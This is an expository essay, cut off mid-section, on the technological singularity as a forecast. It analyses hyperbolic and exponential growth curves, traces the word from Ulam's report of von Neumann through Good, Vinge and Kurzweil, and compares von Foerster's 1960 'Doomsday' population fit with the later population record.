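# The Technological Singularity as a Forecast: Von Neumann's Remark, Hyperbolic Growth and Kurzweil's Dates

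## What the singularity hypothesis claims and how its growth curves differ

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes human life so fast or so deeply that it bears little resemblance to life before. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that accelerating technology will bring this change within a limited time, and in some versions by a calculable date. The word goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil attached dates to it. Supporters point to the growth of world population and output, lists of historical milestones that come closer and closer together, the falling price of computation and, more recently, the measured abilities of AI systems.

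Most of this evidence consists of a rising curve and an argument about where the curve leads. The evidence is harder to judge because people use "singularity" for several different claims and "exponential" for curves that go on to behave very differently.

### Three claims under one name

Writing in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI research group he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. He gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

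Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, which let a forecaster say roughly when a given technology will arrive. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, and he put the doubling time of the overall rate of progress at about a decade. He called the result a rupture in human history, but he wrote that growth rates "remain finite" and that the break exists only from the viewpoint of present-day human beings. He also thought that people today can say meaningful things about life after the rupture.

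In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the creation of minds more intelligent than ours would bring a point at which "our models must be discarded", leaving us mostly unable to predict what follows. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, fast progress would bring a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of the claim that we could not predict such minds with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess at its level. The example proves less than it seems to, because a spectator who cannot predict the machine's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win.

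The third claim is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design an even better machine, which could design a better one again, and so on. The argument relies on this feedback loop and doesn't require data on past trends.

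Each claim can hold while the other two fail. Human engineers could keep technology accelerating for another century without ever building a superhuman mind, which is roughly Vinge's glut of riches. A single superhuman mind could arrive after decades of slow progress and build nothing better than itself, yet still make the future unpredictable in Vinge's sense. Good's loop could start from a flat growth curve, because his premises concern only what happens once the machine exists. Some things would also remain predictable in an explosion. If it ran until it hit physical limits, as in Yudkowsky's strong version, physics would give some indication of where it would stop.

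Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can see that far. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would depart from the old trend. So a long record of population or computer prices bears directly on the acceleration claim, but it bears on the other two only with further argument, which usually depends on the kind of curve the record follows.

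### Where the infinite value comes from

Let X stand for whatever is growing: people, dollars of output, calculations per second. One equation covers the two most important cases:

dX/dt = cX^(1+ε)

The left side is the amount X gains per unit of time, and c is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, which is cX^ε. The feedback exponent ε therefore measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. At ε = 0 the rate is simply c, however large X becomes. At ε = 1 the rate is proportional to X, so a quantity that has doubled also grows at twice its earlier percentage rate. (Below zero the percentage rate falls as X grows, and the growth is slower than exponential.)

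With ε = 0 the solution is exponential growth:

X = X₀e^(ct)

Here X₀ is the starting value. Every doubling takes the same time, ln 2/c, or about 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent. X eventually passes any given level, but it is finite on every date.

With ε = 1 the equation becomes dX/dt = cX². Putting everything with X on one side gives dX/X² = c dt, and integrating from the start to time t gives

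1/X = 1/X₀ − ct

The right side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at t* = 1/(cX₀). Since X is one divided by that shrinking number, X grows past every bound as t approaches t*, without any sudden change in the inputs. This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) suggests that a population's growth rate could be proportional to the square of its size if growth depends on pairs of people. N people form N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is close to half of N² for large N. The roboticist Hans Moravec found another route to this kind of growth, which links the acceleration claim to the explosion claim. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) supposes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at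 a steady pace, V obeys the equation with ε = 0 and grows exponentially. If computers do the work, at a pace proportional to their own speed, V obeys the equation with ε = 1 and reaches infinity on a definite date. Moravec called the multiplying assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it.

In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate grows exponentially. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it from dX/dt = X log X, whose solution is X₀ raised to the power e^t. This curve overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date, so it does not predict a date for a singularity. Kurzweil preferred this kind of curve, partly because, by Ord's account, he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

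Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. Ord writes it as an exponential with a small amount subtracted:

dX/dt = kX − kX²/K

While X is far below K, the subtracted term is negligible and the curve looks exponential. As X approaches K, that term grows to equal the first and growth stops, which gives the curve its S shape.

### One quantity that doubles in twenty years

If X grows exponentially from 1 to 2 in 20 years, every later doubling also takes 20 years.

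With ε = 1, the hyperbola is X = 40/(40 − t), where t is in years. The denominator is the time left before year 40, and X doubles whenever the time left halves. The first doubling therefore takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The sum 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never passes 40, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 40.

Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, derives the same rule and applies it to his own hyperbola, which takes 540 years to double from AD 1000, 490 years from 1100 and 40 years from 2000. He warns against quoting any doubling time for such a curve, because the figure is immediately out of date.

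The four curves in the table all start at 1 and reach 2 after 20 years. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every 20 years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola (ε = 1) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 39 | 3.86 | 7.28 | 40 | 3.51 |
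| 40 | 4 | 8 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 60 | 8 | 128 | no meaningful value | 5.59 |

A growing quantity reaches infinity in finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The double exponential in the table doubles in 20 years, then in about 11.7, 8.3 and 6.4, but these times shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit and the curve stays finite at every date.

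In the equation above, any ε greater than zero produces an infinite value at a finite date, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. The date depends heavily on ε. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the value becomes infinite in year 40 when ε = 1, in about year 68 when ε = 0.5, and in about year 299 when ε = 0.1. Anyone who calculates a date from a fitted curve has therefore made a choice about ε, sometimes without mentioning it.

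### How the curves look on paper

On a plain plot, with equal steps of X marked at equal distances, three of the four curves look alike, nearly flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. The logistic curve looks like that too until it bends over. In an exponential, the bend from flat to steep is an effect of the axes, though readers tend to take it for an event. Every stretch of an exponential has the same shape as every other, so extending the plot by a few doublings moves the apparent bend to a later date. This makes Kurzweil's description of the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth hard to pin down, since a pure exponential has no such phase.

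On a logarithmic plot, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A logistic curve starts out straight and then levels off. Double exponential and hyperbolic curves both bend upwards, and the hyperbola becomes vertical at t*. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines this way, found an upward bend, and interpreted it as a double exponential. If the data are sound, the bend rules out a plain exponential but doesn't show which of the faster curves is right.

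A reciprocal plot, which shows 1/X in place of X, helps distinguish these curves. Growth appears as a fall. The hyperbola with ε = 1 becomes a straight line that reaches zero at t*; in the worked example it passes 0.5 in year 20 and 0.25 in year 30. An exponential becomes a convex curve that approaches zero without reaching it. The double exponential eventually does the same, while the logistic curve levels off at 1/K. The drawback is that everything larger than ten times the starting value lies in the bottom tenth of the plot, so a recent slowdown, perhaps the most important feature of the data, may be too small to see.

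Nielsen uses the reciprocal plot to argue against dividing growth into a long stagnation and a later explosion, as historians and economists often do. A hyperbola is a straight line on this plot, so it has no point where the change could be placed. He is right that a hyperbola can look like a sudden take-off without containing one, and a real discontinuity would show up on the plot as a kink. His further conclusion, that the same mechanism must have driven both the slow and the fast growth, does not follow. Bellina and colleagues derive hyperbolas from quite different processes, so a common shape is weak evidence of a common cause.

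All these methods are weak on early data. In the table, the four curves are between 1.33 and 1.43 in year 10, and no two differ by more than about 7 per cent at any time in the first 20 years. Measurements with errors of that size could not distinguish them, even though one curve goes to infinity at year 40 and another never passes 10. Moravec noted that his hyperbola, at the right stage, "might be mistaken for exponential".

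In one of his cases, early growth really is exponential to any practical accuracy, and doesn't just look that way because of measurement error. If people keep working steadily while computers contribute more and more, speed V obeys dV/dt = V + V², and the square is negligible while V is small. The logistic equation has the same form with a minus sign in front of the square. A long, clean exponential record is therefore compatible with either a later explosion or a later plateau, depending on the sign of a term that was too small to measure while the record was accumulating.

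### What happens at the infinite value

No population or economy can become infinite, so a hyperbola that fits the past must stop fitting before t*. Ord writes that he is not sure anyone in the field believes otherwise. He compares this to physics, where a singularity in a model marks where the model breaks down and some behaviour it left out takes over.

The prediction of infinite growth at a finite date comes partly from treating growth as perfectly continuous. Bellina and colleagues stress that versions of their models that move in separate steps never reach infinity at a finite date. If growth in the worked example is added once a year instead of continuously, X is about 15 in year 40 and about 700 in year 45. X still grows explosively, so this objection weakens the case for a specific date more than it weakens the concern about explosive growth.

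Writers have interpreted the date in two ways. Some take it as a sign that growth must slow down beforehand, because resources are finite. Others, especially in "big history", the field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as one story, take it as a sign of a coming transformation. Bellina and colleagues think the formula supports neither interpretation. A slowdown would come from limited resources or other outside limits, and their equations include no term for these, so t* can't show when a slowdown is due. They also find no direct evidence that current growth rates will last long enough to produce a transformation.

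Ord's more limited defence of such models is that a hyperbola may describe only a short stretch of time and still cover an enormous range of growth. In the worked example, a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting value would interrupt the curve about two weeks before year 40, after almost ten doublings. A ceiling at three times that starting value would interrupt it before year 27, while the curve still looked much like an ordinary exponential.

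## Von Neumann's remark and how the word spread

Writers on the subject usually cite one sentence in an obituary as the earliest use of "singularity". Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, and within a year Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician and his friend for 25 years, finished a memorial article about him. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which made humanity seem to be approaching "some essential singularity" in its history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

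### What Ulam's sentence can establish

The sentence contains no year for the singularity, no growth curve and no mention of intelligent machines. Ulam doesn't date the conversation, which could have taken place at any time in his long friendship with von Neumann. People tend to place it in the 1950s, when Ulam published the article.

It is also unclear whose word "singularity" was. Just before the sentence that contains it, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on the worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The singularity sentence has no quotation marks, and this was not a printing error. The same sentence appears word for word, also without quotation marks, in a draft that Ulam sent on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been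 a professor. The institute's archive holds this draft together with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958).

The surrounding text supports attributing "essential singularity" to either Ulam or von Neumann. On the following page Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", using a mathematical term figuratively. He seems to have chosen it with some care, since the draft has "analytic prolongation", and he could easily have supplied "essential singularity" himself. But he also recalls that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", so the term could just as well have been von Neumann's. Printing the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann therefore claims more than Ulam did. In 1993 Vinge correctly introduced the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase, but he then added that von Neumann "even uses the term",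 which the paraphrase doesn't establish.

If von Neumann did hold this view, its weight depends partly on how good a forecaster he was. His friend Ulam thought that von Neumann's extraordinarily detailed knowledge of history shaped his forecasts, and said that most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but none did. Ulam suspected that he viewed history too rationally, possibly under the influence of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice that he had helped to create. Ulam kept no systematic record of these forecasts, and they concerned events a few years away, so they tell us little about how well von Neumann could predict a turning point with no date.

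### The mathematical sense of the phrase

Analytic continuation extends functions of complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and so fill a plane instead of a line. If such a function is smooth enough ("analytic"), its exact values on any small patch of the plane determine its values everywhere it extends to. Ulam used the term as a figure of speech for someone who knows the past so well that he can work out the future from it. Analytic continuation requires exact starting values and one function that holds throughout, and we have neither for history. Even slight errors in the starting values can make the continuation badly wrong.

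A singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The hyperbola in the earlier worked example, X = 40/(40 − t), has a mild kind of singularity, called a pole, at t = 40. The size of X grows without bound as t approaches 40 from any direction. Multiplying X by (40 − t) removes the singularity and leaves the constant 40. The formula also gives values after year 40, such as −2 in year 60, although a population cannot be negative.

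A function behaves much more erratically near an essential singularity. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. The function is about 22,026 at z = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. As z gets closer to zero, it grows without limit on the positive side and shrinks toward zero on the negative side. If z approaches zero along the imaginary axis, the function's value keeps a constant size of 1 and moves around the unit circle faster and faster. Within any distance of z = 0, the function comes as close as you like to every complex number, and multiplying it by a power of z does not remove the singularity.

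In the technical sense, an essential singularity is a point near which a function follows no single trend, not even towards infinity. That would fit Vinge's claim about unpredictability better than a hyperbola with a date. But nothing shows that von Neumann or Ulam meant the technical sense. "Essential" is also an everyday word for "fundamental", and Ulam wrote only of the appearance of approaching a singularity. Those who connect the remark with fitted hyperbolas are adding the hyperbola themselves. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that he borrowed the term from mathematics to mean a place where some regularity disappears, and noted that nothing there has to become infinite.

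### What von Neumann published himself

Von Neumann set out his own views in a 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, which he wrote as a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The essay covers the acceleration that Ulam describes but does not use the word "singularity", and the crisis it discusses has a different cause.

In his account, the industrial revolution supplied cheaper energy, easier control of people and machines, and faster communication, and each made the other two more effective. Von Neumann thought that most activities had not sped up as a result, because human reaction times and habits fix their pace. Faster technology instead let people do things on a larger scale in the same time, so armies, markets and states spread over larger areas. He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to be viable military units, and that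 nuclear weapons would soon make every existing nation as vulnerable as Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

This expansion had worked as a safety valve, but the size of the Earth limits it. Once the effects of technology span the globe, further acceleration can't be absorbed by spreading them over a larger area. This is an argument for a real discontinuity whatever the shape of the growth curve, because exponential growth and growth at a constant number of miles a year would both reach the limit. Anyone can check that the limit exists without fitting a formula to the growth.

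Von Neumann rejected bans on dangerous technologies because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and a ban would need worldwide enforcement. He thought eliminating war would be better, but doubted that people's revulsion against it would last. He instead recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. He added that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them. This is hard to reconcile with the remark that human affairs "could not continue", unless one stresses the qualifier "as we know them".

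Von Neumann predicted in the essay that energy might be free "a few decades hence" and that deliberate intervention in the climate would probably come about as soon. Neither happened. He declined to give a firm answer on whether the crisis would lead to war before 1980, and he warned that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out wrong.

In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece from about the same time, von Neumann also estimated that the total capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or a thousandfold increase in ten years. He called this astounding and used it to show how complex weapons work had become. He did not project this growth to a future date in either piece, or suggest that computers would design their own successors.

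### Henry Adams's dates

The American historian Henry Adams had already extended a curve to a date in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He finished it on 1 January 1909, and it later appeared in his book *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and proposed that human thought passes through phases too. A Religious Phase gave way to a Mechanical Phase around 1600, in the time of Galileo and Bacon. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase of pure mathematics and metaphysics.

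To get dates, he assumed a "law of squares". The average speed of thought in each phase is the square of the speed in the phase before, and each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length. If the Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Religious Phase before it lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300, about 17½ years, until 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, a little over four years, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams conceded that the Mechanical Phase might run another hundred years, which would move the end to about 2025, but he thought the difference negligible.

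He also mentioned that a physicist might regard the Mechanical Phase as having closed around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. He did not work out that case, but his rule makes it easy to do:

| Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase lasts | Ethereal Phase lasts | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
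| 1600–2000 | 20 years | 4.5 years | 2024 |

The end date therefore shifts, almost year for year, with the historian's opinion about when an intellectual era closed. Under one of the options Adams allowed, the limit had passed 19 years before he wrote, and all three dates are now in the past.

The square-root rule has a worse defect, because its answer depends on the unit of time, which is arbitrary. Three hundred years is 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years, and the one after it lasts less than eight months, which puts the end in 1905. If Adams had counted in centuries, the end would have come in about 2205.

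Adams's sequence has an end date because he stopped at the four-year Ethereal Phase. If the rule is continued, the next phases last about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and the lengths approach one year. An endless series of phases that long never finishes, so the sequence has no finite-time singularity.

He admitted that the method was loose, writing that if one arrangement failed to fit the facts, the physicist could assign new values and try again. He also left open what would happen at the limit. Thought might subside into a long stationary period, or the change might be as surprising as that of water into vapour. Writers on fitted hyperbolas still disagree about which of these two outcomes to expect.

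### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

Unlike Adams and Ulam, the statistician I. J. Good described machines taking over the work of invention. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". This was several years before the paper that usually gets credit for the idea. Good thought the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

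The better-known paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The volume it appeared in has a 1965 copyright, though some bibliographies date it to 1966. In the paper, Good defined the ultraintelligent machine and called the runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He admitted that he could not guess what principles the later machines would use, which comes close to Vinge's claim about unpredictability. He also thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but not against the feedback argument, since that argument doesn't depend on a date.

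History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good's 1965 paper with the concept. This is fair only if "singularity" means the intelligence explosion, as it now often does. Chalmers, for example, uses the two terms for the same thing in *The Singularity*. Good's own term was "explosion". Ulam reported an older and different claim, about accelerating technology in general.

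The current use of the word comes from Vinge. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his short piece in *Omni* magazine for January 1983. There he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that science-fiction writers like himself could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

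Vinge thus attributed the singularity to the creation of minds greater than ours and made unpredictability the main point. By his own account, he did not try to look at precursors until he wrote the 1993 essay, where he cited Ulam and Good. His use of the word may therefore owe nothing to von Neumann, and he said in 2001 that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing".

Two sources make small errors about the *Omni* piece. *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, another page on the History of Information site, dates it to January 1993, ten years late. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) calls it the first use of the term in its modern technological sense. It may be the first in print, but the 1982 panel came earlier.

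The 1993 essay added dates. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. A fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for the past thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, when no AI system surpassed people in all areas, but 2030 has not yet passed.

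Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast were wrong, which is unusual in this literature. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. If the minority was right, computers might be ten billion times too weak to match the brain, and Vinge thought that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. His forecast began from a hardware trend, but it also depended on claims about brains and software that the trend alone could not confirm.

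### Kurzweil's use of the word

The word's meaning had begun to shift before Kurzweil adopted it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which a character credits the singularity to Vinge but explains it as change so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This description is close to the conversation Ulam reported and leaves out superhuman minds. By 1997 the writer Damien Broderick was giving readers a date, "around 2050, or maybe even 2030".

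Kurzweil tied the word "singularity" to measured trends, especially in the price of computing, and his forecast of 2045 became the best-known date. He expects superhuman machines to arrive as part of a smooth trend that continues after them. At the 2005 talk, Vinge listed Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might still dispute afterwards. He contrasted it with a "hard takeoff", which might be over in less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

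Anyone would call a hard takeoff a discontinuity, but with a soft takeoff people could disagree about when the singularity happened, or whether it happened at all. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, while describing it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

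## Curves fitted to world population

On 4 November 1960, the journal *Science* published a forecast that had both a date and measurements to support it. Ulam's sentence about a singularity had no date, and Henry Adams had no measurements to support his dates. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve went to infinity late in 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois. The paper's full title gives the day as Friday, 13 November. That day has passed, so readers can now compare the whole forecast with what happened.

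### Cooperation and the hyperbola

Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Each extra fruit fly in a milk bottle leaves less food for the others, so growth per head falls and the population follows a logistic curve to a ceiling. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this true of creatures that communicate too poorly to do anything but compete. Creatures that communicate well can form coalitions, and in the extreme case a whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might be better at fending off hazards and improving living conditions, so growth per head would rise with numbers. (The economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of population and technology on a similar idea.)

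They offered this tentatively and wrote it as a growth rate per head of a₀N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. That is the growth equation from earlier with a feedback exponent ε of 1/k, and its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t₀ is the date of the singularity, which they called "doomsday", and K is another constant. Population is therefore a constant divided by a power of the time left until t₀.

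For data they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. These came from encyclopaedias, almanacs, demographers' books, a League of Nations yearbook and a UN bulletin, and the authors dropped any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, and got:

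- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation, a kind of average error, was about 7 per cent. They estimated k from the data, and the value was so close to 1 that the curve is almost the plain hyperbola with ε = 1.

As on any hyperbola, nearly all the growth comes just before the singularity. The formula gives about 179 billion people one year before that date. Each person would still have at least a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the singularity.

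"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs its curve backwards as an amusement. The curve gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper accepts that the formula fails in the distant past, because its assumption about communication loses its meaning when people are few and scattered. For the near future, it argues that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more. On that reasoning, people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

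### The joke and the proposal

The 0.87 in the fitted date corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error spans eleven years, so the fit could not single out a day. Von Foerster chose the 13th partly because it was his birthday, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the title of von Foerster's paper a "public-relations masterpiece".

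Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Time (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to a simpler point, that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population constant. He and his co-authors cared less about what the level should be than about finding a way to hold it. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or to slightly more than two children per family, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one possible method.

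### The formula against the record

As their most striking evidence, von Foerster and colleagues claim that Charlemagne, with their formula and the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They call the calculations simple but do not print them. Charlemagne had neither the world population figures, which scholars worked out many centuries later, nor the formula, which von Foerster and colleagues chose because it fitted the whole record, including the eleven centuries after his death. The exercise shows that the fitted date becomes more stable as later data are added, but not that anyone could have made the forecast.

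The formula's genuine test began in 1960. The table compares the formula with the dates when the population reached each billion, taken from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The 2023 figure is the World Bank's, as used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The last two columns give the average yearly growth since the row above.

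| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 | – | – |
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.64 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | 8.1% | 1.2% |

For three decades the population was slightly ahead of the formula. The formula gives 5.0 billion for 1990, but the population had already passed that figure in 1987. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, when the population had only just passed 6 billion. The population fell behind the formula in about 1993, the year given in IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). By 2023 the formula's figure was almost six times too high.

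The formula's failure shows up much sooner in the growth columns. Growth peaked at over 2 per cent a year in 1963, according to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), while Johansen and Sornette put the peak in 1970. The formula needed growth to keep climbing, and at some point in the 1970s actual growth dropped below what it required. But the population had moved ahead of the formula during the 1960s, and the formula took some twenty years to catch up. In 1987 the totals alone still seemed to support the formula, more than a decade after growth had stopped climbing and begun to fall.

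The reasons population growth slowed are fairly clear. The earlier boom came from better medicine, sanitation and food supply, which let more children survive, and not from people having more babies. Once fewer children died, families had fewer children, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) gives this account and quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Columbia University, as saying that von Foerster was right about the past but wrong about the future.

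The paper's own figures were enough to reveal the problem. If halving the birth rate would have stopped growth, the birth rate in 1960 was about twice the death rate, and the growth rate was about half the birth rate. Eliminating death would then have only doubled the growth rate. The formula requires the growth rate to double each time the remaining time halves, which first happens in about 1993. After that, even if nobody died, birth rates would have had to rise without limit to keep the population on the curve.

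Birth rates fell about as far as the authors had asked. IBTimes UK puts the global rate at slightly less than half that of 1960. The population is still growing because people live longer, so the death rate has fallen too. The authors had expected this and warned that holding the population steady would become harder every year.

On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to HeadTopics' *Weltuntergang 2026*. Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where they debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Hindustan Times reports that their examples in favour included acid rain and the ozone layer, where alarming forecasts led to international action. It would be hard to add the 1960 paper to that list, because growth peaked within a few years of its publication, and falling child mortality, contraception and city life explain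 the later decline in growth without it.

Professor MacEachern, quoted in The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026), sees the paper as a trick by a man who was also a stage magician and who wrapped careful science in an absurd conclusion to draw attention to a serious matter. That reading matches the paper's tone well, but it does not excuse the fitted curve, because the paper also claims in earnest to be able to "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

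### The replies in *Science*

The article drew enough letters for *Science* to print them in two batches in 1961. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025), critics disliked the forecast of extinction, the lack of a model behind the equation and the equation's suspicious simplicity. The complaint about the model is only partly fair, because the coalition argument is a model and leads to the equation in two lines. But the only evidence for that model was the equation's fit to the population data.

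Critics also objected that a population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy, and HeadTopics presents this as one of their central arguments. The real limit is stricter, because at most about half the population can be pregnant. The objection proves that the formula must fail before the singularity, but little else. The formula's doubling time stays above nine months until the middle of 2025, when the curve was already wrong by a factor of more than ten.

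The authors answered in 1962 with the article "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for what would follow if certain trends continued, and "forecast" for what they expect to happen. The 1960 paper contains both. The statement in its subtitle that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" is a projection, but the authors' boast about predicting the date to within ten years is a forecast.

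Stuart Umpleby lists what followed in *Papers on World Population*. James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in *Science* in 1975, and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" appeared there in 1987. Umpleby's title was correct for total population, since the world had 5 billion people that year and the formula gave 4.66 billion.

The formula also did better for a while than many professional projections of the 1970s and 1980s, as IBTimes UK notes. For example, Frejka's *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* (1973) includes a middle path between two extremes, in which population levels off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. The world has almost reached that number 74 years early and is still growing. Demographers who expected growth to slow were right, but their numbers were too low. The hyperbola was roughly accurate for thirty years, although it wrongly predicted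 that growth would keep accelerating.

### A second date: 2052

By 2001, population growth had been slowing for three decades. The geophysicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette nevertheless argued that the long record pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

They first fitted curves to the UN's figures for the years 0 to 1998, but ordinary curve fitting gave no clear answer. The results were "highly degenerate" because many combinations of date and power fitted almost equally well, with average errors that differed by only a few per cent. When the date was not fixed in advance, the best plain curve put the singularity in 2078, with a power of 1.9, compared with 0.99 in the 1960 fit.

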